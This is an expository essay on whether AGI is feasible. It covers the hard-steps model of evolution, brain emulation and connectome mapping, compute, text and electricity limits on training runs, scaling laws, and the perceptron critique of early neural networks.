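Under SSA, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Other facts about life on Earth can be evidence, as long as our existence didn't guarantee them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way by sound. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1. This works because people could have evolved without echolocation existing. Shulman and Bostrom then look for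 facts about intelligence that our existence didn't guarantee.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Every observer must have intelligent ancestors, but nothing guarantees that clever animals will evolve on distant branches of the family tree. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without being trained to do so, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

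If each of a thousand lineages descended from that worm had only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming as clever as a crow, the chance that even one outside our own ancestry would succeed would be about one in a thousand. At least three did, so the step from primitive nervous systems to fairly sophisticated ones was probably not a fluke.

In a set of slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that this evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve relatively easily. Or the step from an octopus, crow or chimpanzee to a person may be the hard one. Or the worm-like ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which all its descendants inherited. Eyes show how that could happen. They evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present in the common ancestor.

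An AGI has to match the step to human-level intelligence, and we have only one example. This is limited evidence of how hard the step is, because the first species to reach human level may take over its niche and prevent others from following. Our species has outlived all others in the human family. We would expect a single success if the step is nearly impossible, but also if it is fairly easy and the first species to take it blocks the rest.

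### Timing and the hard-steps model

The fossil record shows that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. The Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years, so evolution took most of the available time to produce people.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this near-coincidence shows that intelligent life is rare. Biological evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so the average time that intelligence takes to evolve is probably much shorter or much longer than that lifetime. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it is much longer, only a few lucky planets produce observers, who tend to arrive late. Carter concluded that the average time is much longer, because the path to people includes one or more "hard steps", each of which would on average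 take longer than a planet stays habitable.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the mathematics with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the attempts that succeed, the 100-hour lock takes about as long as the 1-hour lock. A very hard lock has a tiny, constant chance of opening in any given minute, so if it did open within the hour, every minute was about equally likely. When several hard steps follow one another, their completion times are spread like points dropped at random on a line, and n such points divide the line, on average, into n + 1 equal parts.

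Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, writes this as a formula. If a planet stays habitable for a time t_h and there are n hard steps, the expected time of step m is

m × t_h / (n + 1).

If evolution had to pass n hard steps and the appearance of people was the last, people should appear, on average, after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Carter assumed that the Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years, so people arrived 45% of the way through, which fits one hard step (50%). With a more recent estimate of about 5.5 billion years, they arrived 82% of the way through, which fits four or five steps (80% or 83%). The times vary a lot from planet to planet, and Watson gives a range of three to six steps.

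The same reasoning limits how much luck the selection effect could conceal. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only about 21% (0.8⁷) of successful planets would finish within the first 80% of their habitable period. With a hundred steps, only about one in five billion would. So if the model is right, evolution may have needed a few very improbable steps, but ordinary natural selection produced everything in between.

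Hard steps also rarely fall close together. If there were five steps and the last was completed only recently, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contains at most one hard step.

But one hard step could be enough to undermine the evolutionary argument. Carter's original candidates were the origin of the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If only the genetic code was hard, the difficulty doesn't affect AI engineers, because a computer doesn't need genes. If the change in the brain was hard, they may face the same difficulty. For AGI, which steps were hard therefore matters much more than how many there were.

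### The 2025 reassessment

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These seem to fit the model well, because each apparently happened once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three.

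The argument is weak where it infers that an event was improbable because it happened only once. In the version that *Science Advances* published in 2025, Mills and colleagues explain that a likely event could look unique because evidence of other occurrences has disappeared. Plants descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

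The first lineage to evolve an innovation can also use up the resources that a second would need to evolve it. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have prevented other species from evolving human-like intelligence in this way. They add that most abilities behind human technology, such as tool use, abstraction and social learning, exist to some degree in other animals, which makes it harder to identify which step in human evolution would have been improbable.

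Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because the early Earth was unsuitable for us, as it was for complex cells and animals, and took geological ages to change. In their account, each step followed without great luck once conditions allowed it. This contradicts Carter's assumption that if our evolution had been easy, nothing would have delayed it. Mills and colleagues say that their alternative to the hard-steps model is testable, but that they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

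Watson keeps the model but accepts that the planet caused delays. For example, photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. With such delays included, the model implies only two or three hard steps. Watson considers oxygen-releasing photosynthesis a good candidate for one of them and the origin of complex cells a possible one. He predicts that telescopes may find distant planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like today's. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich planets should be more common, so astronomers may eventually find out which account is better.

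We would learn little about AGI from either answer. Watson's best candidates concern the chemistry and structure of cells, which engineers don't have to reinvent. If he is right, planets with intelligent life could be extremely rare without a mind being any harder to build.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence wasn't very hard to evolve, and that SSA gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support. This seems fair, except that the support under SSA weakens at the step that matters most, from the cleverest animals to people. The conclusion also leaves open whether engineers could do what evolution did, and they acknowledge that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the argument. Engineers can aim directly at intelligence, whereas much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other unrelated traits. But evolution took place across a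 whole planet, and they estimate that simulating it by brute force would remain infeasible even after another century of growth in computing power.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy uses the same history to argue against people who say that human-level language is computationally intractable. If people are physical organisms produced by physical processes, and producing such speakers is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps hidden by a selection effect. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but Guerzhoy thinks doubting it is clearly more reasonable than believing in the unlikely event. A sceptic who simply assumes P ≠ NP may therefore be begging the question.

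He is too quick to dismiss the possibility that intelligence evolved by a fluke. If SSA is right, observers would always find that intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was, so their existence is not evidence against a fluke. Evidence against it has to come from crows, octopuses and the timing of events in the fossil record, though that evidence is incomplete.

The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, which requires neither P = NP nor a miracle. Because human brains have a limited size, evolution may have solved only a manageable case of a problem that is intractable in general, as researchers did when they found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a chip. This wouldn't help the sceptic much, because engineers might also face a manageable case.

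Van Rooij and colleagues can escape the dilemma for a different reason. Their theorem is about finding a program that matches human behaviour from samples of that behaviour. Evolution produced speakers without any existing human speech to match. It kept whatever survived, and whatever the survivors did became human behaviour. Similarly, anyone can invent a password in a few seconds, but a stranger may never find that particular password. So the evolution of speakers is consistent with Van Rooij and colleagues' claim. Guerzhoy himself classifies the claim as one about learnability, while his dilemma is about producing speakers by any process.

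Children are a better counterexample, because they learn to talk and act like the people around them, partly from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues regard thought as computation, so they should accept that at least one computational learner can do this. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and can also ask questions and try things out. Children therefore show that a suitable inductive bias exists, but not that engineers can find it.

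### Emulation as a route

Engineers could instead try to copy the bias along with the rest of the brain. This would avoid the theorem, because they wouldn't be working backwards from behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if you asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would contain the memory itself, or report that there was none.

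Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap for doing this, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. The plan is to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. A simulation, in their terms, reproduces only the outward results of a system, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. They list what researchers would need:

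- a way to scan the whole brain at high enough resolution;
- software that traces every cell and finds the connections (synapses) between cells;
- estimates of how each cell and synapse behaves;
- computers that can run the model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

The plan has the unusual advantage that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as someone can copy a program without knowing how it works. They would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI research had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

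Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap contains an answer to Landgrebe and Smith, who say that nobody could measure the brain's roughly 10^26 particles. Someone who emulates an old computer reproduces its stored bits and ignores its electrons. The brain may have a similar level, such as cells and synapses, below which the details don't matter. The brain is probably chaotic, so any copy would soon diverge from the original. But brains keep working despite a lot of random noise, so a model with errors smaller than that noise would behave as the original might have done. The argument depends on there being a level like this in the brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom treat as a question for experiments.

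### What researchers have mapped

In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 a consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have also imaged several whole brains of young zebrafish. Software has traced the cells in those images, and people are now correcting its mistakes.

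In 2025, the MICrONS project published the largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue that also includes recordings of neural activity. It covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and a millionth of a human one. The map contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

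Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The costs below are $100 multiplied by the number of neurons.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | $14 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | $7 billion |
| Human | about 86 billion | $8.6 trillion |

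The figures for mice and humans are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, and people have to spend longer correcting the tracing. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the price would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to about one cent per neuron, after falling 165-fold in roughly forty years. Newer methods might make the price fall faster. One expands the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses, and another gives each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can match its broken pieces.

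### Why the worm's map did not produce a worm

The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has been available for decades. Models based on it can now reproduce particular behaviours, but nobody has a validated emulation of the whole animal. This suggests that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate the worm.

The main reason is that electron microscopes show where cells connect but reveal little about the molecules involved. A wiring diagram drawn from their images often doesn't show how strong a synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, or how that cell will respond. Neurons also release signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the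 wiring diagram predicted, partly because of neuropeptide signalling.

Recording a living brain supplies some of the missing information, but not always enough. If neurons A and B always fire together and raise a third neuron's activity by 10 units, they might contribute 5 units each, or A might add 12 while B subtracts 2. Recording alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, but silencing A would. Researchers can switch neurons on and off with light, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this systematically for the worm's whole nervous system.

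The fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour, but the model still correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. So wiring and a little chemistry can reveal a lot about how some circuits work. However, the model doesn't learn, and it leaves out hormones and most neuropeptides.

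### Which obstacles could close the route

Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers could one day map ever-larger brains but will be able to record only a fraction of their cells for the foreseeable future. The classification in the last column below is inferred from their findings.

| Obstacle | Position in 2025 | Cost, or possibly closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and tracing | Complete for worm and fly, under way for zebrafish | Cost |
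| Storing the images | Up to exabytes (billions of gigabytes) even for a small mammal | Cost |
| Running the model | Simplified models approach human scale, and memory and data transfer are the bottlenecks | Cost, unless the model needs much finer detail |
| Measuring how cells behave | No whole-brain recording of individual signals in any animal | Possibly closed for direct recording in people |
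| Knowing which details matter | Unknown | Open, and it affects every other row |

Recording the brain's activity directly is the approach most likely to fail. Electrodes damage tissue, and light doesn't travel far through a brain. No method has yet recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm or the young zebrafish. Researchers may never be able to do this in a living person.

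Emulating a human brain would depend on working out how cells behave from preserved tissue. If the cells' shape and molecules contain enough information, the only obstacle is the very high cost, but cheaper scanning will not help if preservation destroys something essential. Scientists can test this in small animals by recording an animal's brain activity, preserving and mapping that brain, and checking whether a model built from the map predicts the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting such matched data from worms, flies and zebrafish before attempting mammals. If models of a worm kept failing even after scientists had measured every molecule and connection, that would be much stronger evidence against emulation than the failure so far with an incomplete map.

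If a model of the brain had to include individual molecules, the measurements and computation required could exceed what people could realistically manage, although a computer could still run the model in principle. Zanichelli and colleagues don't claim to know what level of detail is necessary, and they report that experts disagree.

Emulating a brain well enough to produce an AGI would be easier than copying a particular person, because the scan could lose the person's memories as long as the emulated brain could still learn. But learning depends on how synapses change with experience and on chemicals that regulate whole regions of the brain, and most current models leave those chemicals out.

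The slow progress on brain emulation so far is weak evidence that it is infeasible, because few people have tried it. Zanichelli and colleagues, who hope to attract more people to the field, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

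## Whether computation, data or energy would run out first

Few people have tried to emulate a brain, but companies have invested heavily in scaling up neural networks. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI.

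Even a sound method is infeasible if it needs a larger training run than people could ever afford. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Better algorithms could reduce the number needed, and cheaper chips could increase the number people can afford. Nobody knows how many are needed, but comparisons with the brain give rough estimates.

### The brain, a lifetime and evolution

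For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. One way is to count the signals that synapses pass on. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

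Another way to limit estimates of the brain's computation uses its energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

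In 2020, a chip that could do 10^14 FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have reached Carlsmith's central figure for about $100,000. They would also have needed enough memory, fast enough connections and, above all, the right software. In machine learning, developers produce such software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it.

The lifetime figure of about 10^24 FLOP assumes that a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second for its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would put the figure between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

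*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used such yardsticks to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, Cotra estimated that evolution had done about 10^41 FLOP of computation, assuming that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, so the total implies about 5,000 FLOP per second for each animal.

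Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes. They assume a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain, and they use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the network does while handling one second's worth of human experience. P is its number of adjustable values (parameters), and K × P^α is the number of learning signals it needs. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the network better. H might be about a second for predicting the next word, but months for running a business. Raising H from a second to a day multiplies the training computation by 86,400.

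The last column below shows how long it would take to reach each estimate if compute grew fivefold a year, starting from a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Yardstick | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Her weight | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 2 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 8 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 9 |
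| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 15 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 20 |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these are far too low. Her lifetime median is well above 10^24, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. If growth continued at those rates, a training run would match the evolution figure 18 to 24 years after Grok 4.

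Growth would stop long before then. Suppose Grok 4 cost $500 million to train and computation becomes a million times cheaper, the largest fall Cotra allowed for. A run of 10^41 FLOP would still cost about 10^17 dollars, nearly a thousand times the world's annual output. Current chips, including their cooling, perform perhaps 2 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the run would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 90,000 years, and even chips a thousand times as efficient would need 90 years' worth. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore infeasible. AGI could need even more than 10^41 FLOP, because that figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and evolution may have been lucky.

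### What follows from passing the lifetime figure

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than the lifetime figure. Grok 4 took about 500 times the lifetime figure. PaLM was not as capable as an adult, which suggests that neural networks learn less efficiently than children, that something else was missing, or both.

This counts against the simplest hope, that AGI would arrive once computers could do as much arithmetic as a growing brain. It is much weaker evidence against the route as a whole. A child starts with a brain shaped by evolution and learns from far less text than a model does, so equal computation would not make the two equivalent. The brain may also do more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate. At 10^21 FLOP per second, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, more than any known training run has used.

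Cotra gave the lifetime anchor hypothesis 5% of the weight, so ruling it out completely would raise the probability of each of her other hypotheses by only about a twentieth of its original value.

### What more computation buys

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to the computation, data or parameters used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used efficiently for training. To halve the error, C must grow by a factor of

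2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in computation reduces the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a millionfold increase. If computation grows fivefold a year, that increase takes between eight and nine years. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error would take only about a thousand times as much computation.

Prediction error is a different quantity from ability, so these numbers may be less discouraging than they seem. Prediction error is an average over all the words in a text, including many unimportant ones, while ability on a long task can depend on rare mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step wrong 1% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. If its error rate halves, it finishes 61%, and the length of task it can complete half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138.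 A small drop in prediction error can therefore bring a large gain in ability, or no gain if the model only gets better at predicting routine phrases.

Since about 2024, companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This requires a way to grade attempts, but no human-written answers. Grading is easy for a computer program or an arithmetic problem but hard for a business strategy. Reinforcement learning also runs into Cotra's horizon problem, because a model that works for hours on a project may get a single grade at the end, whereas a model that predicts text gets feedback on every word.

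Developers can also spend more computation each time a model answers, by letting it reason at length or make several attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If software can reliably pick out the correct answer, the model becomes much more useful without more training, though each answer costs 50 times as much. The old scaling law for text prediction doesn't describe either of these methods, so a forecast based on it alone could be badly wrong about how much models will improve with more spending.

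### Dettmers and Fu on physical limits

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that AI is close to the physical limits of computing. (He later said that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text, mostly from his dictation.)

His argument starts with memory. A processor has to move data to the place where it calculates, and shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data. Memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area. Chip makers could easily add more arithmetic units, but these would sit idle waiting for data.

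Dettmers claims that the performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips used for AI, peaked relative to their cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once. For example, they made chips faster by storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4, and there is little room to go lower. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

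He also claims that linear progress needs exponential resources. While chips were improving exponentially, developers could keep progressing on a fairly steady budget. Without better chips, their budgets have to grow exponentially, so he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Dan Fu, who leads the low-level chip software team at Together AI, a company that sells AI computing, replied a week later. He argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that models answering questions often use less than 10% (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). He also argued that developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips, so the effect of the newest ones had yet to appear, and he expected further gains from training with 4-bit numbers.

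Fu is right that software can recover a lot of wasted capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how programmers made a DeepSeek model run 110 times as fast on the same type of AMD chip within 26 days. But much of this gain came from fixing a first version that was extremely slow, at about 20 tokens a second per chip.

By his figures, raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give five times as much useful computation, which equals one year of growth at the recent rate. Using 4-bit numbers to double the speed again would add about five months. If Dettmers is right that chips have stopped improving, the gains Fu describes would postpone the limit by only a year or two.

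But it isn't clear that they have stopped. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run rose about tenfold after GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the largest known run used about 25 times as much computation. By these rough estimates, each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as before. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which Dettmers expected to hold progress back. Both measures count newly bought chips as well as better ones, so they don't directly test his claim about cost.

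The two debated these points in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the delay caused by computers storing data in one place and processing it in another.

Even if he is right about chips, his conclusion doesn't follow, because he never estimates how much computation AGI needs. If it needs ten times as much as today's largest training runs, two more years of scaling would be enough. His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes the ability to do physical jobs. He argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect, but a lack of that data wouldn't prevent a machine from matching people at cognitive tasks. He adds that human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't supply the energy. Data centres don't have this limit, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

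### Text, electricity, chips and money

Training data may run short before computation does. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public text people have written amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These figures allow for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. A common rule, from work at DeepMind in 2022, is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens could support a model with at most 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so this model would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP to train. With 1,000 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

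For electricity, the table below assumes a 100-day run at 2 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule. For comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data centre, has a capacity of just under one gigawatt. For spending, the table uses Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest economy's annual output, or about $300 billion, and her assumption that the price of computation halves every two and a half years.

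| Resource | Assumed supply | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Date reached at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 | late 2027 |
| Human text, central estimate | 300 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^28 | around the end of 2027 |
| Electricity | 100 gigawatts | 2 × 10^29 | early 2029 |
| Human text, high estimate | 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 | mid-2029 |
| Money | $300 billion | 10^30 | 2030 |

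These calculations are rough, and any of the dates could be wrong by a year or more. Still, text and electricity would probably become serious obstacles before money does. A shortage of text would be easier to work around than a shortage of electricity, because reinforcement learning and text written by models can replace some of it. Electricity has no substitute, although more efficient chips need less of it and companies can split a training run between several sites.

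Chips seem less of an obstacle for now. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, which together have as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100s. At 20% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run about seven times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. Supply is very uneven, though. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

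Time is also a limit, because a company that trains a model for several years risks finishing after a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training runs, and suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third (measured on a logarithmic scale), fivefold growth a year would become about threefold.

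Growth in training compute may already have slowed. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release. The trend would have predicted a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. But RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep secret how much compute they use, so a larger run may have gone unreported.

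All the limits in the table are at least a hundred times below Cotra's median for even a short-horizon network. But her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that her forecast tracks effective computation, which also counts improvements in how well developers use each FLOP. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the short-horizon requirement would have fallen about 500-fold from 2020 to 2026, to 2 × 10^29, which is within some of the limits in the table. The medium-horizon requirement would still exceed all of them, at 6 × 10^31. So whether this route runs out of resources depends largely on how long a horizon AGI needs and how long algorithms keep improving, and neither is well known.

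### The price of a fixed ability

The price of getting similar results from AI has fallen very quickly. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for under $12, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The price fell nearly 400-fold, although the first price was unusually high because the preview made many attempts at each puzzle.

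People disagree about whether useful work is also becoming cheaper. Optimists point to falls like this one, while the philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the cost of AI agents is rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks they can do. Both trends could be real, because the cost of tasks AI could already do can fall while the cost of the hardest tasks it can manage at the time rises. If the price per token falls tenfold but a harder task takes 50 times as many tokens, each attempt costs five times as much.

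Failed attempts also add to the cost. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds one time in five, a completed task costs $10 on average. If a person must also spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the average cost rises to $35. Checking can be a large part of the cost of real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

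Whether AGI is feasible depends less on what the most advanced systems cost at first than on whether that cost later falls. An AGI that cost $1,000 an hour to run would still be an AGI, and if prices kept falling as they have, it wouldn't stay expensive for long.

### Signs that a route is running out

A fall in the exponent of a scaling law would be an early warning. If it fell from 0.05 to 0.03, ten times as much computation would reduce the error by 7% instead of 11%, and halving the error would take ten billion times as much computation instead of a million times. But some error in predicting text is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose. Prediction could therefore improve more slowly as the error approached that minimum, even while abilities kept improving. Researchers would also need to track success on difficult tasks, including how it changes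 with reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer.

A slowdown in efficiency gains would be more worrying. If algorithmic improvements took several years, rather than eight months, to halve the computation needed, and chips also stopped getting cheaper, progress would depend almost entirely on bigger budgets.

Budgets can't keep growing at the current rate. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Spending has therefore tripled or quadrupled with each 14-point gain, which roughly fits Dettmers's rule about linear progress. Part of that money pays for serving customers, so the cost of progress itself may be rising more slowly. Even so, three more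 such increases would take a company that now spends $40 billion a year to well over $1 trillion.

If the index then flattened as budgets levelled off, that would be good evidence that this way of scaling had reached its limit. If it kept rising despite flat budgets, the gains would be coming from better methods, and the limits on computation, text and electricity would matter much less.

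## Claimed ceilings of language models

Some critics think language models would fall short of AGI even with unlimited computation, text and electricity. They argue that the models can't represent the necessary computations, that small errors ruin long tasks, or that training on text doesn't teach the models what they need to know. Neural networks faced a similar objection in the 1960s, and the mathematics behind it was correct.

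### Perceptrons and the networks that followed

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the neural networks of the day. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the weights are a and b, they must meet four conditions:

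- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so t can't be negative.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so a > t.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so b > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so a + b ≤ t.

The two middle conditions imply that a + b > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any that do. Minsky and Papert also proved more general results. For example, if each of a perceptron's detectors covers only part of a picture, the perceptron can't determine whether the number of black dots is odd or even.

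A second layer solves the two-input case. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and a final unit subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more but suspected that studying them would be fruitless. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which made multilayer networks practical to train by tracing a network's error back through its layers to adjust every weight.

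Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold for the perceptrons they studied, but don't cover the later networks. Guerzhoy notes that people sometimes read Minsky and Papert as claiming that even multilayer networks couldn't tractably represent complex functions at available scales, but they proved nothing that strong.

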